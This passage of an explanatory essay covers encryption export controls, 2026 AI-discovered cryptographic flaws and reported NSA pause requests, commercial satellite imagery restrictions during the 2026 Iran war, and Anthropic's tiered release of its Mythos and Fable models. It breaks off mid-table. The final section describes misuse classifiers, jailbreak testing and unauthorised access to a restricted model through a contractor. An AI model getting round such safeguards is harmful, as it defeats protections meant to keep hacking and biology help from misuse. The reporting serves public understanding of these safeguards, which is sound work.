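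Officials had a serious case for controlling encryption. Courts had long allowed wiretaps, and unbreakable telephone encryption would make those orders useless. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that Ramzi Yousef, who planned to blow up eleven American airliners over the Pacific, had kept encrypted files about the plot on a laptop in Manila. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, had instructions from his handlers to encrypt his files. Officials could also argue that the Clipper chip protected honest buyers better than anything else on sale, and that they were asking only to keep a power they already had.

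Critics of the Clipper chip first objected that spies and terrorists wouldn't buy a telephone to which the FBI could get the key. Supporters replied that most criminals use whatever is on sale. That argument holds only if stronger telephones without a spare key are hard to find, so a voluntary chip needed the export rules to keep its competitors weak. Foreign governments and companies had no reason to buy it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the wiretap feature. The chip checked the block of data used for wiretaps with only a 16-bit checksum, so a forger needed about 65,536 tries on average to find a fake block that the chip would accept. This took about 42 minutes. The government adopted Clipper as a standard, but almost nobody bought it.

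Diffie and Landau object to the way officials argued for the policy. Most American interception targets other countries, many of them friendly, and governments don't like to discuss this, so officials spoke of terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, whom nobody would defend. This argument had an unexpected disadvantage for the intelligence agencies. Police need access to one suspect's messages with a court order, while spy agencies want to search everybody's without being noticed. As the proposals moved towards what police needed, the agencies supported them less vigorously.

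In 1996 the software company Lotus agreed to something like a small version of Clipper. It gave foreign buyers of its Notes program a 64-bit key but encrypted 24 of the bits so that only the NSA could recover them. At Deep Crack's speed, breaking a message would take the NSA up to 12 seconds and anyone else up to 6.5 years. The arrangement was public, but some customers in Sweden, including members of parliament, were startled to learn of it from a newspaper in 1997.

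### A programmer, a student and sixteen experts

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy and gave it away. It used keys far longer than export rules allowed, and copies soon appeared on the internet and abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government took no action over the book, and in January 1996 prosecutors dropped the investigation without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book influenced that decision.

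The State Department treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 it told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could export a textbook containing the source code for several strong ciphers. When he asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, the department classified the disk as a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm on the internet, challenged the rule itself. He sued the State Department in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is censorship in advance, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. He won in the district court, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could hear the case, but they never did. The government issued new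 regulations, and the court granted its request to declare the case moot. Bernstein's victories put pressure on the government, but they left no binding ruling from that court on whether the export controls had been lawful.

The objection that was hardest to dismiss came from a panel that Congress had requested. Its sixteen experts from government, industry and science wrote the National Research Council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Several had held senior government posts, and thirteen received security clearances. The panel found that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, even though strong codes would make work harder for police and spies. Opponents of the controls had expected it to side with the administration. It recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export, and advised the government to try key escrow on its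 own communications before pressing it on anyone else. It also judged that the country could debate the policy without secret information, which weakened the old reply that critics would think differently if they knew what officials knew.

### How the controls came down

The administration gave way in stages between 1996 and 2000, often offering less than the market already wanted.

In 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions system to the Commerce Department. The change was smaller than Commerce's milder dual-use rules suggested, because State Department staff moved along with the task and the Justice Department gained a say. The administration also set a two-year period from 1997 in which companies could export DES fairly freely if they promised to build systems that let the government recover keys. In September 1998, before the period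 ended, it dropped that condition for keys of up to 56 bits. A machine called Deep Crack had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier, and customers around the world were asking for 128-bit keys.

The United States then tried to get its allies to adopt similar controls. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, to restrict exports of mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits, but this success didn't last. Soon afterwards, a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries that monitored commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying for their own companies. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, acknowledged that economic spying was part of the purpose, while the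 US government said it didn't pass secrets to American firms. Whether or not it did, European governments now had their own reason to want strong encryption.

By 1999, a bill to free most encryption exports had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September that year, before the House could vote on it, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. This conceded most of what the bill would have required but, unlike a law, left the executive free to reverse the change later. Gore was also running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

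The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export "retail" products with keys of any length after one government review, which was supposed to take no more than thirty days. Retail products were those sold widely and in volume without being customised for each buyer. Anyone could post open-source code on the web after notifying the government. Sales to foreign governments still required a licence in many cases, and equipment meant to protect a country's communications networks didn't count as retail. Foreign governments and communications networks are the NSA's main targets, so the agency kept the controls it valued most. In June 2000 the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, and the United States matched it within weeks.

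To explain why the government gave up so much in less than a decade, Diffie and Landau point first to the internet, which created millions of customers for encryption and made it very hard to stop a program at a border. Open-source software made regulation even harder. Export law assumed that an identifiable company sold a finished product, but volunteers in several countries might write an open program together, and a foreign programmer could add strong encryption to one that had left the United States without any.

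The export rules also hurt the government itself. Armed forces and agencies wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the rules had discouraged companies from putting strong security into it. Custom products were too expensive, so the only way to get strong encryption into commercial products was to let companies sell it abroad.

Diffie and Landau judge that the controls worked for forty of their fifty years. An official from the period could reasonably call that a success, since each year of delay let governments read messages for another year. The policy was hard to revive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor any colleague in Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

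### Weak codes that outlived the rules

Computers around the world still supported weak encryption after the controls ended. Under the old rules, exported web software had used RSA keys of only 512 bits. (RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys in the table because factoring a number is far quicker than trying every possible key.) Programmers kept support for these "export-grade" keys so that old and new machines could still connect, and most then forgot about it.

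In March 2015 researchers in France and the United States announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could trick a web browser and a website into using a weak export-grade key, even though both supported strong ones. Breaking the key took about eight hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted such keys. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website. The site held no secrets and ran on a contractor's computers, but the NSA's own policy had helped to create the weakness.

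Two months later, a group that included some of the same researchers announced Logjam, a similar flaw in another method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites that offered secure connections. Most of the vulnerable sites shared the same few 512-bit numbers, so after a week of preparatory calculations an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute.

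These two discoveries show why estimates made while a control is in force will probably understate the harm it causes. The State Department weakened these keys in the 1990s so that the NSA could read foreign messages. Fifteen years after the rules ended, American banks, shoppers and government offices were still exposed, and by then anyone with $100 could exploit the weakness. Poor programming also contributed to both flaws, and neither discovery proves that criminals used them.

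### December 2026

Governments discovered most of the early secrets in this history or heard about them first, but in 2026 two private companies made such a discovery before the public did. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the codes on which internet security depends. The flaws do not affect the newer US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which use different mathematics and which the government designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

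They had told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

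This is the companies' account of their own conduct, but governments support its main claim. In a notice on 2 December, quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up the change and warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key codes, was affected. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. So a few people know what the weaknesses are, some firms and allied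 governments know a little, and everyone else knows only that they should replace their encryption.

The New York Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. According to Faisal, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by the next day. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, which he said included Google, and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, relays a Reuters report that the agency was also considering requiring security clearances for these researchers, limiting commercial models' ability to find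 weaknesses in codes, and demanding a first look at new discoveries.

These accounts differ on the timing. Wheatley writes that Anthropic stopped in October and that Google and OpenAI stopped in November, yet he also dates the order to halt to the week of the NSA's public warning. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the reports. The request is well sourced but contested, and no outsider has seen its terms.

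If the reports are right, the NSA can argue that banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace their encryption before new attacks leak. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work from the companies, which handle their own security. He also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the expertise to handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Wheatley, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He also raised the old problem that the agency has two jobs, so outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is making the decision. Clearances would probably exclude the companies' foreign researchers, perhaps even from work they had done themselves. A pause that binds only American companies could also help Chinese ones, whose best models are only about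 90 days behind, according to some experts.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, made the scientific case against slowing the research a day after the Times report. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer cooperation between the companies, security agencies and academic researchers, and accepts that people who find a dangerous weakness should disclose it carefully. But she argues that codes become trusted by surviving open attack, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. The two AI companies, which have their own reasons to dislike a government-imposed slowdown, cited her argument in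 their statement.

History mostly supports her view that containment doesn't last. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for only about four years before outsiders discovered it, and in 2026 two competing companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. Differential cryptanalysis is an exception, because IBM and the NSA kept it secret for about sixteen years. But far fewer people were looking for such attacks in the 1970s, and none of them had an AI model to help.

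Her distinction between disclosure and research still leaves the NSA some room. Keeping an attack secret for a year while people change their codes is ordinary good practice, and the agency publicly urged them to change, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to keep reading their messages. Secrecy is harder to judge after the change. The NSA also collects other countries' encrypted messages, and a weakness in the old codes will still let anyone who has stored such messages read them. An agency with an archive will therefore still have a reason to keep the details secret after defenders no longer need it to.

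## How is commercial satellite imagery restricted, and who still sees it?

Until the 1990s a few governments had sharp pictures from space almost to themselves, much as they had once had strong codes. The first American spy satellite programme, Corona, ran from 1960 to 1972, and by the end its cameras could show objects about two metres across. In 1972 NASA launched the first Landsat satellite, whose pictures anyone could buy. Each pixel covered about 80 metres of ground, so the public could make out forests but not the trucks that the government could see.

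That advantage lasted only until other countries sold something better. France began selling pictures with 10-metre detail in 1986, and by 1992 Russia was offering 2-metre pictures from former Soviet spy cameras. That year Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which opened the business to American companies. Each company needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and ocean agency.

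### The power to close the shutter

In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive that made shutter control a condition of licences for commercial imaging satellites. Officials could order a company to stop taking images whenever they decided that national security or foreign policy required it.

A newspaper ordered not to print a photograph can go to court and will usually win, using the First Amendment argument that Daniel Bernstein made against the encryption rules. An order to a satellite operator takes effect before any newspaper has the photograph. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that this timing largely protects such orders from a constitutional challenge, and that the government had never formally issued one as of May 2026. Officials have instead limited how sharp the pictures may be, bought the pictures so that nobody else could, and asked companies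 not to sell them.

### Limits on sharpness

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres, so it fills about eight pixels at one-metre resolution and about two at two-metre resolution.

| Width of one dot | Dots covering a car | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.08 | Free European Sentinel-2 images |
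| 3 m | 0.9 | The sharpest of Planet Labs' daily images |
| 2 m | 2 | US limit on images of Israel until 2020 |
| 1 m | 8 | Ikonos, the first high-resolution commercial satellite (1999) |
| 0.5 m | 32 | US limit for most customers until 2014 |
| 0.4 m | 51 | US limit on images of Israel since 2020 |
| 0.25 m | 130 | US limit for most customers, announced in 2014 |
| 0.1 m | 810 | Analysts' estimate for a US spy satellite in 2019 |

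The limits gave the public less detailed pictures than the government, just as the public got a degraded GPS signal. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could take pictures with 41-centimetre detail. Its operator sold those to the US government and blurred them to 50 centimetres for almost everyone else. In 2014 the Commerce Department let companies sell sharper pictures, after years of complaints that foreign competitors were catching up. The last row of the table comes from a rare slip in 2019, when President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad on Twitter. Outside analysts concluded from its detail that a secret satellite had taken it.

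Congress set a separate limit for Israel in the Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which since 1997 has barred American companies from selling images of the country that are sharper than those available from foreign commercial suppliers. NOAA set the limit at two metres and applied it to the Palestinian territories too. Kruczek, a former US Air Force officer, points out in the history *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (2026) that the limit should have loosened whenever foreign cameras improved. By 2012 European and South Korean companies were selling sharper images of Israel to anyone who asked, but NOAA kept the limit at two metres until 2020, when it acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries were offering better images and lowered the limit to 0.4 metres. For about eight years, American companies were barred from selling images that anyone could buy abroad.

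NOAA also rewrote its general licensing rules in 2020, basing them on foreign availability, a test that the munitions rules for encryption had lacked. The agency now sorts satellites into three classes. If customers can get much the same pictures from sources outside US control, the government gives up its power to order the company to stop. If only other American companies sell such pictures, the government keeps that power, because it can give all of them the same order. Satellites whose pictures nobody else can match may also face temporary extra conditions. Any order must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

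### Buying the pictures

On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to every picture of the country that the Ikonos satellite had taken since 11 September or would take under the contract. The company Space Imaging owned Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with one-metre resolution. According to Kruczek, the initial coverage cost just over $1.9 million and the arrangement lasted about five months.

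The agency could use the extra pictures, which were easier to share with allies than secret ones. But it could have bought them without exclusive rights, which served only to keep the pictures from others. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called the deal "disguised censorship", while Space Imaging's government affairs director called it "a wonderful business transaction". Journalists had no order to challenge in court, because the company had sold the pictures to one customer. The deal resembles the contracts under which Alcoa allegedly paid power companies to withhold electricity from its rivals.

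Unlike the other methods, buying up images gives the government a financial reason to stop when secrecy is no longer worth the price, which helps the people excluded. Buying also becomes impractical as the number of suppliers grows. When war began in Gaza in 2023, the defence analyst Todd Harrison noted that there were too many commercial providers for the government to buy up everything. Planet and Maxar, the two largest American providers, limited or delayed their Gaza images anyway.

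### Ukraine loses its pictures

The US government also buys commercial images to share with allies. In 2025, when President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, his administration temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the United States had bought. The year before, Ukraine had signed a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would use them.

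The suspension alarmed other governments that depended on American images. Columbia Journalism Review reports that companies such as Vantor, formerly Maxar, then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data streams. It gives no figures, and many of these governments were already raising their defence budgets. Still, allies that saw another ally lose access during a war have a reason to pay for a system that Washington cannot switch off. Some of that money may go to the same American companies that reported the interest.

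### Planet Labs and the Iran war

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, more often than any other commercial company. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases, journalists relied heavily on Planet's pictures to show damage to the bases, and to show that the United States had probably hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, where about 175 people died. President Trump denied American involvement. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), many news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

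On 6 March, Planet began to delay new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reports that customers usually got such images within a few hours. Between 9 and 11 March, depending on the account, the company lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied and NATO personnel and civilians. A spokesperson said that no government had required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, a reprint from the Washington Post.

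The company changed its explanation on 4 April, when it announced that it would withhold the images indefinitely. It told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do this voluntarily. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported that Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended. The company would release individual pictures for urgent needs or in the public interest, but Kruczek notes that it did not say who would decide which pictures qualified.

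The new hold covered images taken since 9 March. If the 14-day delay had worked as announced, customers already had access to images taken up to about 21 March, so Planet was withdrawing nearly two weeks of images that anyone with an account could have saved. This would do little to stop an adversary who had been watching closely, but more to hinder a journalist who looked for the images later.

In early July, after almost four months, Planet restored access to about 250,000 high-resolution images taken since 9 March. The BBC analysed them and found damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. Later reports show that this did not end the restrictions, although SatNews, a trade publication, said it had.

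### What is still in force

On 6 October 2026, Apollo Mapping, which resells satellite images from several operators, told its customers that it still could not deliver high-resolution images of some areas. Its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* says these "security zones", which had also covered places in Europe and North America, had shrunk significantly in the preceding weeks as tensions eased. The company does not say which operators set the zones.

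A month later, the New York Times opinion video *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) described a blackout that had lasted for much of the year. Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer who studies conflicts through satellite images, said that several American companies had sold good pictures of the region before the blackout. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon and that Planet had only partly restored access. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that the companies were still limiting access. Both outlets were retelling the New York Times, so they don't independently confirm its reporting.

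As of early December, some restrictions remain, over a smaller area than in the spring. Customers can get the images of Iran that Planet began withholding in March, but they might not be able to get everything from the region. It isn't clear whether Planet kept some zones closed in July or closed them again afterwards. Militarnyi reproduces Ballinger's map of the restricted areas. In April, Planet said its hold would last until the war ended, but gave no date.

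The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Such regulation could give officials more control over what these companies sell to other customers.

### Vantor's version

Planet said that the government had asked every provider to withhold images. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The company says it alone decides when to restrict pictures, under a policy it has had for years. During a conflict, it may limit who can order new images, or buy existing ones, of places where allied forces are operating or that adversaries are targeting. But The Washington Post reported in May that both companies had complied with government requests.

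Vantor's conduct supports part of its account. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) confirms that the company had restricted pictures of American bases for years, so the controls over the Gulf extended an old practice. Its treatment of journalists changed more abruptly. In early March a Vantor executive wrote that widely available images make it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Columbia Journalism Review found that within days the company had stopped its occasional releases of Gulf images to the press.

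A satellite company may know what its biggest customer wants without an explicit request. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, awarded Planet, Maxar and BlackSky what it called its largest contracts ever for commercial images. Planet's defence and intelligence work grew by more than 50 percent in 2025. Its shares rose more than 16 percent in the days around the April announcement, which Kruczek attributes to investors who expected the government to rely on such companies even more. "When your largest customer is also the government that regulates you," Bill Greer told the BBC, the difference between voluntary and involuntary "gets very thin". Murphy quotes him in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*. Greer knows the business because he used to work for Maxar, but he also has a stake in the argument because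 he now runs a non-profit that wants to launch its own satellite.

### What outsiders could and could not see

The US government had its spy satellites throughout the war. Planet's satellites kept photographing the region, though the company had stopped publishing the images. Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* said in March that dual use "doesn't necessarily mean equal priority".

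Iran's state-affiliated news agencies published high-resolution satellite images of damaged American bases from the start of the war. The Washington Post reported that Russia had given Iran intelligence for its attacks, and the Financial Times found that Iran had acquired a satellite in 2024 that a Chinese company built and launched. Another Chinese company, MizarVision, published images and analysis of American troop movements. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places when American companies stopped offering them.

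Iran's images became the main evidence of how badly it had damaged American bases. The Washington Post published its count of the damage in May, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). Reporters compared 128 images released by Iranian outlets with free images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellite and, where possible, with Planet images. They verified 109 and excluded 19 because the Sentinel-2 images were too blurred for a reliable comparison. They found no sign that Iran had altered any. Older Planet images showed ten damaged structures that did not appear in the images Iran had released.

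The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. The true number was probably higher, because they had no pictures taken after 14 April and, where they lacked a sharp picture, they counted one structure even if Iran's image appeared to show several. Ara's *The military cost of the Iran war for the United States* reports a later BBC count of 20 damaged sites. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to discuss the findings in detail, but a military spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive and said such assessments can mislead.

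Iran had good reason to publish images of its hits but not its misses. This bias matters little for the count, because a destroyed hangar is destroyed no matter who photographed it. It matters more for judging Iran's skill. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images for the Post, concluded from the absence of stray craters that the attacks were precise, but Iran had chosen most of those images. He also warned that American commanders may have let some missiles hit unimportant targets to save interceptors.

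The free European pictures couldn't replace Planet's. A New York Times journalist told the BBC that he could no longer tell cars from other vehicles, as the table above would predict for a ten-metre image. Ballinger had helped monitor destruction in Gaza since 2023 by combining European images with sharper American ones. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, reports that without the sharper images it is harder to identify what kind of building an attack destroyed and which weapon was used, both of which matter to a war crimes investigation. Oxfam had used satellite pictures of Gaza to check whether water systems its staff couldn't reach were still working, and to decide what equipment to send.

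Journalists replaced some of the missing images by buying others from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars each, and the investigative group Bellingcat used European radar data to map damage. These methods take time, and the independent investigator Benjamin Strick says the most important period is the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the parties are still arguing about what happened. The lack of real images also made room for fake ones. Amir Farhand, the founder of an Australian mapping platform, told the BBC he had seen a large rise in fake satellite images during the war.

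### Was a two-week delay enough?

An enemy can use a picture taken a few hours ago to find aircraft and missile batteries, and one taken after an attack to decide whether to fire again. Harrison, who had doubted in 2023 that the government could buy up every image, told the BBC that American and European commercial pictures would be "enormously valuable" to Iran, which has few satellites of its own. These are good reasons for a delay, and some of the restriction's critics accept them.

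It is uncertain whether Iran ever used American companies' pictures. American officials and members of Congress suspect that it did, and a May article in SatNews cites unnamed "frontline reports" that forces in the region had used them. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence of such use. An intelligence agency with proof would probably keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence doesn't settle much. Even if the suspicion is right, Iran's other sources of imagery limit how much the restriction could have achieved.

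Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies who checked the Post's analysis, told Columbia Journalism Review, "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem." He doubted that an indefinite hold added anything and guessed that officials were reacting to embarrassing discoveries. His argument is hard to rebut for targets that move, because a two-week-old picture of a missile launcher is of little use to someone who wants to hit it.

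Old satellite pictures can still reveal habits and changes to buildings. The Post's images suggest that the United States lost an E-3 radar plane in Saudi Arabia after repeatedly parking it in the same place on an unprotected taxiway. Old pictures can also show which buildings the Americans have repaired, where they have built shelters and which kinds of attack did the most damage. So there was a reasonable security case for withholding pictures of American bases for longer than two weeks.

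That case doesn't cover everything Planet withheld, so the restriction is broader than the stated danger. Iranian soldiers can inspect the craters at their own bases, so withholding pictures of them didn't keep Iran from knowing about the damage. Pictures of Gaza and southern Lebanon have even less to do with American bases. Officials may have had an undisclosed reason, such as hiding the positions of allied troops, but the Pentagon declined to explain the request.

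Embarrassment doesn't explain the whole pattern either. When Planet restored the images of Iran, they largely supported the American and Israeli accounts of the campaign, according to an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes quoted by Кенер (2026) in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*. The hold had therefore hidden evidence of American success as well as losses. An official who wanted to hide only the losses would have restricted a different area. Haste and a preference for simple rules, which Yandle might have expected of regulators, could explain why the hold covered a single large area, but not why it lasted for months.

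A formal order would have forced officials to answer some of these questions. Under the 2020 rule, they would have had to choose the smallest area and the shortest period, and they couldn't have ordered a company to stop if foreign suppliers offered much the same pictures. By making a request instead, they obtained an indefinite hold on images of most of the Middle East without meeting either condition. (The NSA reportedly also relied on a request when it wanted AI companies to pause their cryptography research.) Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), a legal analysis published by a centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that governments should not leave such decisions to companies and should write them into licences or issue formal directions. This would give the government more control over the companies, but it would also produce a document specifying the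 area and a date, which the people shut out in 2026 never had.

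## Who gets the strongest AI models, and who decides?

When Planet withheld its pictures of Iran, its customers lost access to them altogether. AI companies can restrict their products more precisely because their strongest models run on computers they control. They can sell two customers different levels of access to the same model and change either customer's access at any time.

### Project Glasswing

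Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, started with a much blunter restriction. In the spring of 2026, it kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview from nearly everyone. The public learned of the model when the company accidentally exposed a draft blog post that described it as far ahead of other models at hacking (Fortune, 2026). Shares in several security firms fell by 5 to 11 percent because investors feared that such models would reduce demand for the firms' products.

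On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing. Eleven named partners, including Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to look for flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding flaws and writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Other developers would soon have similar models, and some might not handle them safely, so the makers of the most widely used software needed a head start.

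The company offered partners up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published examples of flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

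By 2 June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of which work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

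That standard favours size, which is defensible because a repair to Linux protects everyone who runs it, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. But the repair does nothing for a hospital that depends on its own booking system.

Each new partner also gave intruders another way in. According to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, unauthorised users reached Mythos through a third-party contractor. This is thin evidence, because an AI system wrote the entry's summary from news coverage. The entry describes no attack that followed. The risk would still grow with the number of partners. If each partner had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent with 50 partners and 87 percent with 200.

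### How one model became two products

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing's members. Anthropic said the two versions differed only in their safeguards.

When a member of the public sends Fable a request, a separate AI system called a classifier checks it for possible misuse. If the request involves hacking, or almost anything in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The company lifts the safeguards for approved customers, but only in their own field. A security team can ask Mythos how to break into its own server, but its questions about dangerous viruses still go through the classifier.

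The classifiers also screen for distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic said it wanted to stop developers in authoritarian countries from copying its model's abilities and releasing them without safeguards. The classifiers also protect its lead over competitors, so the company fills both roles in Yandle's theory, the Baptist who supports a restriction on moral grounds and the bootlegger who profits from it.

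The company reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but this average can hide much higher rates among some users. If security and biology specialists accounted for 5 percent of sessions, and the classifiers interrupted four-fifths of those sessions and no others, the overall rate would be 4 percent. Yet most of the specialists' sessions would include answers from a weaker model.

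It is harder to judge how well the safeguards resist attack. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on any request, and didn't find one. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it didn't have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It managed the release partly by giving up precision, choosing to block too much at first and narrow the filters later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to the public.

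Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US government directive against foreign users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The company later restored them with the same division.

### Who could use what in December 2026

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can use Fable 5.2, and developers can build products on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged security requests usually go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Only security specialists and life scientists whom Anthropic has approved can use Mythos 5.2.

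Fable and Mythos both cost $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model produces. The planned price of Mythos Preview in April was $25 and $125. Since Mythos costs no more than Fable, Anthropic does not seem to be restricting it in order to charge more for it. The two versions also perform similarly outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research tasks.

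Some customers get the results of Mythos but can't give it instructions, so they can't ask it for an attack. Since August, large business customers have been able to run it over their own code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer the model themselves.

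In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, an older scheme for vetted security workers. The merged program now has three access tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
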